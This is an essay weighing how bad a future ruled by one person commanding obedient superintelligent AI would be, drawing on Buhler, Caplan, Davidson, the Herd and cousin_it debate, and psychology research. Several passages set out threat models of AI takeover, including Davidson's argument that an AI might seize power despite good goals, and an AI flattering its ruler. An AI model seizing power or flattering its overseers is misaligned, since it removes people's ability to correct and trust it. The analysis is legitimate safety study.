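Both of these routes require a powerful AI to end up serving someone who wants harm. Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, works out how that could happen. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. Buhler imagines a well-meaning company called AliceLab that is about to deploy the first AGI, Alice, while a malevolent rival called RedQueenLab works on its own, the Red Queen. Humanity has to develop AGI, and then any one of the following is enough:

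- RedQueenLab deploys the Red Queen, and no other AGI immediately overpowers it. RedQueenLab might have kept up by its own efforts, stolen AliceLab's work, or bought it from a criminal.
- Someone malevolent has authorised control over Alice, either as a key employee or through a political institution that can coerce the company.
- Someone malevolent takes control of Alice without authorisation, through an attack that corrupts it permanently.
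- Someone with milder ill will gives an AGI goals that turn out far worse than intended. The AGI might extrapolate the person's values into something monstrous, fail to follow them in some strange way, or end up with the reverse of Alice's goals.

Buhler gives no probabilities, but separating the paths is useful because blocking one leaves the others open. Better computer security would make theft harder but would not stop a head of government who can order the company to hand over control. Heads of government also account for more than half of the risk of extreme power concentration in the estimate described earlier.

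A malevolent person could meet every condition on Buhler's list and still control only part of the world, because surviving the first encounter with other AGIs is much easier than gaining secure control over most future resources.

### Digital minds as labour or entertainment

If digital minds are possible, a ruler could make them suffer without hating anyone. The ruler might create billions of them for scientific research, monuments or lifelike games without caring whether they feel anything, then delete them when the task ended.

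Human workers have some protection because they can strike or run away, and because other people sympathise with them and pass laws. A digital worker can't strike if the ruler can pause, copy and edit it. Outsiders may not know that it exists, and if they do, they may doubt that it can suffer. These protections could be weak even where power is widely shared, but under a single ruler nobody could enforce them against the ruler's wishes.

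Suffering wouldn't arise this way if it didn't help get the work done. Someone who can edit a mind might get better results by making it love its job, and software that feels nothing might be cheaper. Althaus and his co-authors worry that a ruthless regime could gain large economic advantages from methods that also cause extreme suffering. Those advantages matter most to a regime with rivals. A secure ruler can tolerate slight inefficiency and has less to lose from kindness, although someone completely indifferent may never consider it.

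The exception would be if pain helped keep AI systems obedient. A single ruler depends on their obedience for everything, so a method that makes them even slightly more reliable could be very attractive, however much pain it causes.

Suppose the worst feasible future scores −100 on the earlier scale, and working minds use 10% of all resources. If those minds suffer at 1% of the greatest possible rate, they contribute 0.1 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.1 units of suffering. A ruler who deliberately built a perfectly efficient hell could cause the same amount with only 0.1% of all resources. But careless exploitation could easily cause as much suffering as deliberate torment, because it could be part of nearly everything the ruler does.

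### Mistakes in instructions to powerful AI

A ruler with good intentions could also cause a catastrophe. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that these risks, called s-risks, are comparable to human extinction in severity and probability. They also argue that superintelligent AI could either cause such suffering or help prevent it, so the outcome depends heavily on what people tell it to do.

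An almost correct instruction to an AI may be more dangerous than a completely wrong one. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have little reason to keep sentient beings around, so the result would probably be near zero on our scale. An AI whose goal was close to a good one would keep enormous numbers of them, and any error in their treatment would affect them all. Such near misses preserve minds but get their welfare wrong. For example, a ruler might order an AI to keep every citizen alive forever and forget to make an exception for people who want to die.

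A reversed goal would be worse. If the ruler told an AI to maximise happiness minus suffering, and a programming slip or an attacker flipped the sign, the AI would maximise suffering minus happiness. Buhler points out that a sign flip leads to the worst results only if the original goal was about welfare and gave more weight to larger amounts of it. A ruler who asked only for peace and obedience to the law would risk much less from a flipped sign than one who asked for galaxies full of happy beings.

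Other people would normally notice such mistakes and object. Under a single ruler they are less likely to object, because they may be afraid to. Caplan notes that in totalitarian regimes calling attention to a looming disaster comes close to disloyalty, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Making the arrangement permanent would also preserve the mistake, because a ruler who regularly reloads the original version of the AI to keep it from drifting would reload the mistake with it.

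A near miss, however, requires an AI that can remake a galaxy but still misunderstands what the ruler meant. An AI that understood people well would know that an order to keep everyone alive was not a request for endless pain, and a ruler who was still in charge could stop an AI that got this wrong. The estimates of power concentration assume that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If that is true, most near misses would not happen. The main remaining danger is that the AI does what the ruler intended, but the ruler is wrong about which minds can suffer or what is good for them. Waiting before doing anything irreversible would greatly reduce that danger.

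### How oppression could become permanent

A ruler might only want people to obey. Totalitarian governments tried to control nearly every part of life to change human behaviour. Caplan estimates that they killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He argues that only a small part of the brutality was necessary to stay in power, and that most of it was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

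None of the main regimes stayed totalitarian for very long, which Caplan attributes mostly to luck rather than inevitability. Internal revolt played little part in ending them. Stalin's and Mao's governments were very secure while they were starving millions of people, and reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. In Caplan's view, Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, despite the 1944 plot. He would probably have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars.

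| How totalitarian rule ended | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign armies defeated the regime | Nazi Germany in 1945 | No other independent states |
| The leader died and a milder one took over | The Soviet Union after Stalin, China after Mao | Life extension, or a faithful digital copy of the leader |
| Senior officials lost faith after seeing richer, freer countries | The Soviet Union in the 1980s | A world government, or brain scans and genetic tests that expose sceptics |

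A brutal dictatorship may become less harsh under its next ruler. Khrushchev, who followed Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping, who followed Mao, freed much of the economy, although China remained a dictatorship. New leaders were more likely to relax the system if they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could prevent that comparison by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind countries that kept learning from each other. Eventually one of those countries might be able to overthrow it at little risk.

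A world government would have no freer country to envy and no rival to fall behind, so it could stagnate safely, and stagnation might even help it last. Caplan thinks better surveillance would matter much less, because past totalitarian regimes were already good at suppressing ordinary dissent and the main threat to them came from hidden doubters within the ruling party.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would appear within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never fell, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. He admits these are guesses, but they show how important he thinks it is for part of the world to remain outside the regime's control.

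Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically and to become totalitarian later, if at all. Bostrom suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the others, but in 2008 Caplan thought it highly implausible that the country could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough. A country whose AI improved fast enough might prove him wrong, as discussed earlier. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* adds a more gradual possibility, in which governments introduce surveillance to stop people from misusing dangerous AI and then extend it to other purposes.

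The technology that makes oppression permanent could also make it less painful. A ruler with robots for workers and soldiers does not need to terrorise people into working or fighting. Caplan accepts that drugs or genetic engineering might create a population that wants to do whatever the government asks, which would make extreme brutality unnecessary. And while life extension would stop a milder successor from taking over, it would also give the same ruler centuries to mellow.

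### How the scale of oppression compares with engineered suffering

Suppose a single ruler makes most people live as they do in North Korea, where nearly half of the 26 million inhabitants are malnourished and the government runs political prison camps. If one unit is the net suffering in one year of such a life, ten billion people living this way on Earth for a billion years would suffer 10¹⁹ units. That is an s-risk (a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale) by any standard. If about 100 billion people have lived so far, for about 30 years each, those 10¹⁹ years of life would be roughly three million times as many as all humans have lived to date.

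Digital minds could make the numbers much larger. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and a human brain uses about 20, so the Sun could power 2 × 10²⁵ minds as efficient as brains. In the table, each future lasts for a billion years, and torment is 100 times as intense as life under oppression.

| Future | Minds | Intensity | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppression of everyone on Earth | 10¹⁰ | 1 | 10¹⁹ |
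| Torment of 1% of today's population | 8 × 10⁷ | 100 | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Torment of digital minds, using a millionth of the Sun's energy | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 100 | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Oppression of digital minds, using all of the Sun's energy | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 2 × 10³⁴ |

Engineered suffering that uses a millionth of one star's energy would be about 200 billion times as large as oppression on Earth, mostly because it would involve far more minds. It would match a billion years of that oppression in about two days. A hell for 80 million people causes slightly less suffering than oppressing ten billion, and ordinary misery among enough digital minds causes far more than torment among fewer.

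If digital minds can't feel anything, the last two rows fall to zero, and oppression and deliberate torment become similar in size. If there is a 10% chance that they can, the expected suffering in the third row is still 20 billion times the total for oppression on Earth. There is some reason to distrust such a huge number, because it depends almost entirely on a guess about what computers can feel.

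The comparison also affects how oppression counts in the case against a single ruler. On the earlier scale, where the best feasible future uses billions of galaxies, the suffering of ten billion people barely affects a future's value. A ruler who oppresses everyone on Earth and leaves the rest of the universe empty produces a future worth about zero. That is a terrible loss if the alternative was worth 20 or 100, but most of it is missing happiness. Multiplying the suffering by 2, or even by 1,000, would barely change the result.

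### Unfreedom without suffering

If Caplan's docile population were happy as well as obedient, its future would count as good on the scale. Caplan compares it to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, and many people would find such a world horrifying even though few of its inhabitants suffer. One explanation is that self-government matters in itself. A slave remains unfree under a kind master, because everything good in the slave's life depends on the master's continued goodwill.

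When people have been designed to approve of their ruler, the ruler has chosen their wants in order to stay in power. That may be the worst part of the arrangement, even if these people have lost nothing they want. Parents and schools also shape what children want, but children can later reject what they were taught, and there are many different parents. Caplan similarly argues that parents' choices about genetic engineering would keep people diverse, while a government could use the same technology to root out individuality and dissent.

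We can include this view in the calculation by subtracting a penalty for unfreedom, U, so that V = H − wS − U. In the earlier invented example, a single ruler and broad control each had an average value of 20 at equal weighting. If living under a single ruler reduces the value of every outcome by 5 points, the ruler's average falls to 15, while the spread of outcomes stays the same. The penalty is the same for the kindest ruler and the cruellest, and it does not depend on giving suffering extra weight.

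It is much harder to say how large U should be. If it grows with the number of subjects, a benevolent ruler over trillions of happy people does more harm in this respect than a tyrant over a small population. The ruler could reduce this harm by letting people govern themselves in most matters, but could not remove it while keeping the power to overrule them. Someone who shares Dean's view of autonomy would make U larger than any possible gain, so they would not need to compare the best and worst futures.

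## How likely a ruler is to be cruel, and what secure power does to people

A cruel ruler could cause more suffering than all of history so far. How much that should worry us depends on how many people have cruel motives, whether they are unusually likely to seize power, and how they would change once nobody could take it from them. Psychologists have measured cruel traits in ordinary people and in a few groups of managers. Nobody has ever held secure control over the future, so any claim about what it would do to a person's character is partly guesswork.

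### Cruel traits in ordinary people

Psychopathy is a lack of empathy and guilt, often combined with reckless or antisocial behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults, none drawn from prisons or clinics. On average, 4.5% counted as psychopaths (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). Rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

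Much of this variation seems to come from how researchers define psychopathy. The usual standard is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which an assessor scores using an interview and the person's records. Studies that used it or its short version found an average rate of 1.2%, while studies that used other methods, mostly questionnaires, found 5.4%. Neither figure is clearly right for our purposes. The checklist was designed for prisoners and gives points for things like juvenile delinquency, so it can miss a callous person who has never been in trouble. Questionnaires rely on people to admit they are callous.

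Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder vary just as much. *What is malevolence?*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey of 43,093 American adults. It found that 6.2% had the disorder if diagnosis required five of the nine symptoms, with at least one causing problems in the person's life. The figure was 1% if every symptom had to cause distress or impairment. The stricter rule leaves out narcissists who are happy with themselves and good at their jobs, who are the ones most likely to end up in charge.

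Sadism matters most for the worst futures, but the evidence on it is thin. The essay reports results from a questionnaire about dark traits, answered by more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked then received two, and 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

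These answers suggest that a wish to hurt particular enemies is fairly common, but they don't show that one person in six would torture strangers. Somebody who agrees with the first statement may be thinking of an abusive parent or a war criminal. As with the survey about creating a hell, agreeing had no consequences, although some respondents presumably hid feelings they were ashamed of. The survey didn't measure how many people would enjoy hurting others regardless of who they were.

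The essay also cites experiments in which sadistic people cared whether their victims really suffered. That makes it less likely that a sadistic ruler would be satisfied with software that only imitates pain.

### Whether cruel people are more likely to gain power

Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9% in workplace samples, against 1.9% in samples from the wider community. This is weak evidence that psychopaths rise to the top, because the workplace figure comes from only 668 people in three samples. These were American managers and executives, Australian purchasing and supply professionals, and the staff of an Australian advertising agency, almost half of whom had junior jobs.

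*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) assessed the managers, 203 professionals whose companies had picked them for management development programmes. According to the trade magazine MPA, eight of them (3.9%) reached the threshold for psychopathy, compared with 0.2% of the general population. That would make psychopaths about twenty times as common among the managers. If the general population's rate is instead 1.2%, the average for the checklist, they would be only about three times as common. Eight cases are so few that a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8% could have produced the 3.9% by chance.

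The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes this study as perhaps the clearest evidence that psychopathy is more common in business, partly because the high scorers tended to hold more senior positions. It still calls the evidence tentative.

Even a modest advantage in gaining power can matter a great deal. Suppose 2% of people are malevolent enough to be dangerous as rulers. If they are three times as likely as others to seize power, the chance that the person who does so is malevolent is

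0.02 × 3 / (0.02 × 3 + 0.98) ≈ 6%.

If they are ten times as likely, the chance is about 17%, and at fifty times it is just over half. So the strength of the selection, which we know even less about than the starting rate, can matter more than whether that rate is 1% or 4%. *What is malevolence?* warns that nearly all the data come from Western democracies. The struggle to lead an autocracy might favour ruthless people so strongly that their share of the population barely matters.

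Althaus and Baumann plausibly explain this by arguing that anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a serious disadvantage where law is weak and rivals kill each other. Their list of dictators who showed clear signs of malevolent traits includes Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Pol Pot, Ceaușescu and two generations of the Kim family. They report that Mao enjoyed watching torture.

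Althaus and Baumann admit that judging the personality of someone long dead is uncertain. Historians may also look harder for cruelty in leaders who did terrible things and overlook it in leaders who did good. And we can't work out what share of dictators are cruel from a list of cruel ones. That would take a full count of dictators, which nobody seems to have done. Althaus and Baumann do name several leaders who governed fairly well in largely autocratic systems, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew.

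People often fail to spot a malevolent leader in time. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think his own trust in Stalin was mistaken. A leader with strong moral convictions can still be malevolent. Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism before he had any power, and Hitler described the slaughter of animals to his colleagues over dinner to put them off meat.

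In the LessWrong discussion of *What is malevolence?*, one reader objected that personality may not matter much, arguing that colonialism lasted about as long as it benefited the colonisers, whether or not they were malevolent. If most historical cruelty had a practical purpose, the number of rulers who were sadists is weaker evidence than it seems about how a ruler with nothing to gain from cruelty would behave.

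### Why more people aim at good than at harm

William MacAskill is more optimistic, arguing in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people sometimes do good things simply because they are good but rarely do bad things simply because they are bad. Most harm is a means to something else or a side effect. A thief wants money, and a factory farmer wants cheap meat. As a civilisation gets better at achieving what it wants, it should therefore produce more good, and it could avoid much of the harm. MacAskill concludes that something close to the best possible future is much more likely than something close to the worst.

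This asymmetry concerns only how likely the extremes are, not how large they are. Sadism, revenge and the wish to see wrongdoers suffer are exceptions. The survey answers suggest that such motives are common, but they are usually aimed at particular people, while goodwill can extend to everyone.

The argument is stronger for humanity as a whole than for one ruler. Among billions of people, those who want others to suffer have to compete with many more who don't. A single ruler is one person, probably not selected at random, and if that person wants others to suffer, the decency of most other people doesn't offset it. The asymmetry is a reason to expect a typical ruler to do more good than harm, but we can infer little from it about how common the exceptions are among people who seize power.

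### Why seizing power is itself evidence

Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that takes over on its own. He starts from the view that AI systems already meet human moral standards better than people do, because developers reward them for being kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded selfishness. He expects this to remain true on average, though he worries that future training will reward getting things done more than being nice.

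However, we should compare the humans and AIs that would take over the world, because the average human and the average AI would not. As an invented example, suppose human values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where higher is better. AI values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because we know less about them. If any human or AI with values below −2 seizes power and no others do, the average human who seizes power scores about −2.4, and the average AI about −2.9. The AI is better on average, but worse among those that take over, because its possible values are more spread out.

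Davidson presents a similar comparison as a graph but says it isn't quite right. Whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and for other people's freedom than on what they would do with the future. An AI might have broadly good goals and still take over because its developers failed to make it obedient. In that case, the takeover is strong evidence that the AI doesn't cooperate, but weaker evidence that its goals are bad.

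Davidson thinks a person who seizes power is more likely to be self-obsessed, with high levels of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, than to be someone who wants to prevent a disaster and then hand power back. He also thinks humans are more likely than AI to do evil things out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange goals might fill the universe with something worthless, but its goals would not specifically include hurting anyone, and developers will try not to reward cruelty in training. People, however, evolved in conditions where cruelty was often an advantage. A human ruler is therefore more likely than an AI to torment people, though also more likely to leave them alive.

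He ends up leaning towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. But he notes that people with dark traits often behave badly because they gain from it, and that someone who already leads the world and has very advanced technology has less reason to. A person who takes over might therefore behave better once their power is secure.

Readers on LessWrong who responded to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about how a ruler with secure power would treat people. One argued that past conquerors were sometimes kind because they needed other people, as Hitler needed his inner circle, and that without that need he might have replaced almost everyone on Earth with something he liked better. Another answered that once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other human beings, such as being loved or admired. But a ruler who wants people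 around may still treat them badly, since, as the first reader pointed out, he can also want them to cower.

Davidson's point about conditioning applies to any estimate of how cruel a single ruler would be, though his essay doesn't compare one ruler with many. Surveys of the general population are only a starting point, and we should adjust the estimate according to how the ruler would gain power. For instance, a head of government who gradually takes over every other institution may have won elections that a coup plotter never faced.

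### The case that secure power improves people

In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, debated this subject with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. They exchanged and revised their statements privately for about ten rounds over a month, then published them while still disagreeing. Both would rather that nobody built a superintelligent AI that simply obeys its owner. Their dispute is about how bad it would be if one or a few people had one, and much of it concerns what power does to character. (Herd also argues that spreading such AI widely would be more dangerous still.)

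Herd accepts that power and cruelty have gone together in history, but attributes this to competition for power. Monarchs who lost their thrones often faced torture and death, along with their families, which gave monarchs reasons to be suspicious and brutal. They also grew old and died, and they depended on advisers who were afraid to tell them the truth. Herd says that secure power "purifies", because a ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems.

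Herd's second point is that rulers caused most past suffering for practical reasons or by mistake. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. Better information would have prevented that. Greed explains other cases, such as the Russian nobles who kept serfs. Herd describes them as selfish but rarely sadistic, since treating serfs better would have cost them money. By his own account, everything he knows about that period came from asking two AI models, so the example is weak evidence for his argument.

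Greed would matter less to a ruler with almost unlimited wealth. Someone who cares only slightly about strangers gives them little when giving means going without. But a ruler who gave away a thousandth of one galaxy would be giving at least 100 million stars, or about one for every 80 people alive today. Herd therefore only has to assume that the ruler cares slightly about others. He calls people "basically good" if they wish others well more than they wish them ill, and thinks this covers the vast majority, including most people whom psychologists would classify as psychopaths.

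Herd also expects rulers to improve over time. He argues that people's behaviour and beliefs depend heavily on their circumstances, and that security is the best circumstance for growth. A ruler would have centuries to think, would hear plenty of criticism, and could ask an honest and extremely competent adviser whether the critics were right. Herd also argues that most people would rather be remembered as a hero than as a villain if both are equally easy, and that few could hold a grudge for centuries. He puts the chance of a good or very good result at 90% to 99%, possibly after a rough beginning.

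Herd thinks secure power would "purify" rulers, meaning that their beliefs and values would become more consistent with each other. He thinks this would be good if those beliefs and values were mostly good to begin with, but a committed sadist might only become a more consistent sadist. Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10%.

### Objections from history

cousin_it answers that subjects have usually suffered more when rulers had more power and less accountability. King Leopold II of Belgium treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horrifically during the same years. Because he was the same man in both places, his personality can't explain the difference, and cousin_it attributes it to how much more power he had over the Congolese.

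Herd attributes Leopold's cruelty in the Congo to his desire for rubber. A ruler whose machines could make anything would have no such reason to enslave people. But it is hard to tell whether power or the prospect of profit made Leopold cruel, because he had both more power in the Congo than in Belgium and more to gain from abusing it. A better test would be a ruler with complete power over people who had nothing he wanted.

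The closest case cousin_it offers is the early United States, which did not need Native Americans for their labour and drove them off their land. Here too the settlers had something to gain, the land itself, but the example shows that people can be worse off when the powerful have no use for them. Even a ruler with plenty of resources might prefer to design new favourites instead of looking after imperfect human beings. Homelessness persists in rich countries that could easily prevent it, and cousin_it takes this as an upper limit on how kind people naturally are.

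That limit seems too strict, since housing the homeless still costs voters something and they disagree about how to do it. A ruler with a superintelligent servant would only have to give an order. But Herd's argument works only if the ruler cares a little about distant people. Many people with money to spare give nothing to strangers, so it isn't obvious that everyone cares even that much.

### Whether a comfortable ruler would change for the better

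Several readers disputed the claim that security leads to moral growth. One argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and only after entertainment and shopping have failed to distract them. A superintelligent AI could provide distractions that never fail. The reader imagines a three-year-old ruler who gets whatever he asks for and whose mind matures only if he requests it. We would not expect him to become a wise adult, and it is unclear why a grown man in the same position would do much better.

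Herd could reply that a ruler who lives for millennia has many chances to become curious about ethics. But the ruler might do something irreversible first, such as editing his own mind so that he never doubts himself. Suppose that each year he has a 1% chance of beginning serious reflection and a 3% chance of making a change that rules it out forever. The probability that reflection comes first is then 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%, whether he lives for a thousand years or a billion.

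Reflection might not make a ruler kind, either. Herd expects most people to end up with something like libertarian utilitarianism, in which the ruler keeps a lot for himself but otherwise wants everyone to be free and happy. The same reader found this far too specific. Most people don't care very much whether their values are consistent, and an AI adviser could just as easily lead the ruler to Confucianism, Christianity or an ideology it had invented, and truthfully tell him that he would find his new beliefs fulfilling.

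Herd replied that the ruler's values don't have to change at all. Someone who feels slightly more goodwill than ill will towards others can just tell the AI to make life better for people. This position is stronger than his original one because it doesn't depend on a theory of moral growth. But it gives up some of the protection that growth was supposed to offer, since a ruler who starts with a bad belief, for example that digital minds can't suffer, might keep it.

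Some evidence about personality also counts against large improvements. Althaus and Baumann report that malevolent traits are fairly stable over a lifetime, partly genetic, and without an established treatment. But *What is malevolence?* cites a study in which even people with high levels of dark traits rated those traits as more unlikeable than likeable. This gives some support for thinking that a cruel ruler might choose to remove his own cruel urges. A ruler with malignant narcissism probably wouldn't, because the condition by definition includes sadism that the person is comfortable with.

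A ruler with a flattering AI could gradually come to see other people as less important, or less real. cousin_it thinks rulers want an AI that agrees with them, and cites the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not have its AI restrict what the government does. Herd replies that a superintelligence would be too competent to flatter by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking.

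Remembering may not help much. Many people choose admiring friends and partisan news without feeling they have deceived themselves. A ruler could ask the AI for "constructive" advice and get it. Herd concedes in a footnote that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this could lead a ruler to ask for flattery outright. Another reader imitated a ruler who considers himself good. This ruler gives bad people "incentives" to reform, makes their lives hell, and asks the AI to rephrase the policy so he feels better about it.

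A ruler safe from violence may still feel insecure in other ways. Many people today are in no physical danger but worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd agrees that this kind of insecurity would remain, though he considers it much milder than the fear of being tortured to death. He also notes that the easiest way to be liked is to treat people well. However, a ruler who can redesign his subjects could more easily alter them to like him.

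### Experiments on power and behaviour

Laboratory studies can at least show whether small amounts of power make people behave worse, but the most famous one, Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is of little use. Students playing guards became so abusive that Zimbardo stopped it after six days. Thibault Le Texier later showed from the archives, in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), that the organisers had coached the guards to be harsh. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC without that coaching, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

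Other striking results have also failed to replicate. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked some people to remember having power over someone, then had everyone draw a letter E on their forehead. Those who had remembered having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to others, supposedly because power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a project that repeated ten well-known experiments at 20 universities and online, did not find this effect.

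Games with real money offer better evidence. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much they and their followers earned. Leaders could take more for themselves at the group's expense, and those with more followers and more options did so more often. More honest people behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. Nobody in the game could overthrow the leader, so this is evidence against Herd's view that competition is what corrupts people.

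In *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen (2009) found that people with power became more aggressive if they also felt incompetent, and that the aggression disappeared when the researchers boosted their sense of self-worth. This is closer to what Herd would predict. In surveys by Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues (2018), people with more power over others were more aggressive and exploitative, while people with more control over their own lives were less so. A secure ruler would have an extreme amount of both, so the first result suggests more cruelty and the second suggests less.

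A 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues may reconcile these results. It found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, but less selfish if it mattered a lot. If that finding is reliable, power mainly frees people to act on what they already care about, and the choice of ruler matters more than anything that happens afterwards.

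None of these studies comes close to settling the debate. The participants had a little power for a short time, or ordinary authority at work, and they knew they would go on living among equals. The money games also measure selfishness more than cruelty. When there is plenty for everybody, people can take an unfair share without hurting anyone, so Herd could accept that power makes people greedy and still expect few of them to torture their subjects. But he can't use these experiments to show that centuries of absolute power would make people kinder. There is some support for the narrower claim that insecurity makes powerful people worse, but the slogan that secure power purifies goes well beyond the evidence.

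### What the 1% to 10% estimate rests on

Herd's estimate is a personal judgement about the people most likely to gain control of advanced AI, not a calculation from a survey or a count of past rulers. He says he is very uncertain and could find no better evidence in any direction. From his reading on psychopathy, he thinks less than 1% of people, perhaps much less, are simply sadistic towards most sentient beings, but that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power.

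Those two beliefs imply how strong he must think the selection is. If 0.5% of people would make horrible rulers, a 1% chance of getting one means that such people are about twice as likely as others to gain control, and a 10% chance means they are about 22 times as likely. If only 0.1% would, they are about 10 times as likely in the first case and 111 times in the second. We can't use the managers in the study by Babiak and colleagues to work out which of these is right, because corporate promotion is a poor guide to how someone might take over the world.

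If the most powerful totalitarian leaders of the twentieth century are a guide, a tenth is far too low an estimate of the share of rulers who would be horrible. Herd would reply that those men were insecure and that much of the killing served to keep them in power. But they also did things that didn't obviously help them, as when Hitler repeatedly watched an execution film. Anyone who thinks those choices show how such men would act if they were secure should go above Herd's range, unless they expect a very different kind of person to win control of AI.

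Herd's range is also wide enough to change the result of the invented comparison from the beginning. With equal weighting, a 10% chance of the ruler's worst result made the ruler and broad control tie, while a 1% chance made the ruler clearly better, and the range includes both probabilities. Even with an exact probability, we could not estimate how much suffering to expect, because a horrible ruler might use only a small part of the universe for cruelty.

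## Whether one ruler or many would more likely reach a very good future

A ruler who isn't cruel could still waste almost all of the future's potential value, for example by building a paradise in this galaxy and ignoring all the others. To compare one ruler with many, we therefore need to know which is more likely to aim for a future close to the best possible, and which is more likely to achieve it.

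### What a single ruler could do better

Rivals waste resources competing with each other. If several groups race to claim the stars, each has to spend heavily just to keep up, including on weapons. A secure ruler has nobody to race or fight, and can carry out a plan for the whole universe without first persuading or compensating everyone who would prefer a different one.

Seth Herd argues that spreading control of artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be dangerous in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), the longer version of his side of the debate with cousin_it. If many people have AI that can invent weapons and build even better AI, the world stays safe only if defence beats attack for every weapon anyone might invent. Herd's examples include viruses tailored to particular people and asteroids steered at the Earth. Preventing all of this would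 mean watching every factory and computer closely, and whoever did the watching would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to avoid.

cousin_it replies in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* that the world's defences will improve too. Somebody else's AI could find a cure for a home-made virus, and the bigger a weapon is, the easier it is for a large power to notice and stop it. He admits that this may not cover everything, since somebody might invent a basement device that threatens the whole world. Herd, for his part, thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, because averaging their wishes would remove most of the risk of truly horrible values. His argument therefore supports few rulers over many better than it supports one over a few.

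The most hopeful argument for a single ruler is that it may hardly matter who the ruler is. Herd asks whether anyone would choose a universe of suburbs, or of empty planets with a superyacht at each, and never change their mind. With centuries to think and an honest superintelligent adviser, perhaps almost anyone would work out what is valuable and then create it. This requires that different people who think carefully reach the same answer and are willing to act on it, but not that power improves anyone's character.

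### Whether careful thinkers would end up agreeing

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this hope in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), after finding that a surprising number of their draft readers shared it. They write about the "correct" moral view, but readers who doubt that one exists can take this to mean the view they would hold after ideal reflection.

People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not survive once everyone has plenty of them. A life designed to maximize bliss might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare us to people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together, but they will be far apart if they keep going for a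 hundred miles. People's values could diverge even faster if they can redesign their own minds.

Past moral progress is also weak evidence. We judge history by modern values, so any trend that led to those values will look like progress to us. Many of the clearest improvements happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and digital minds couldn't either if their designers had made them unable to complain.

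A superintelligent adviser would correct factual mistakes and bad logic, which might remove a lot of disagreement. But the ruler has to want advice about what to value, not just how to get what he already values. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after years of ethical reflection, they would no longer think their partner deserved special treatment. Most people in that position would buy the present anyway.

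They also argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it aren't motivated by it, or avoid learning it because they don't want to be. If there aren't, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same view. Even two people who both wanted as much happiness as possible might each think the other's ideal universe was nearly worthless if they disagreed about which experiences are happiest or which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

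Herd would reply that a ruler with unlimited wealth can afford to be generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people who become extremely rich will spend most of their money on whatever they don't get tired of, but that could be shrines to themselves. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about a ruler, who would be far richer than any billionaire, but it doesn't suggest that great wealth makes people devote most of what they have to others.

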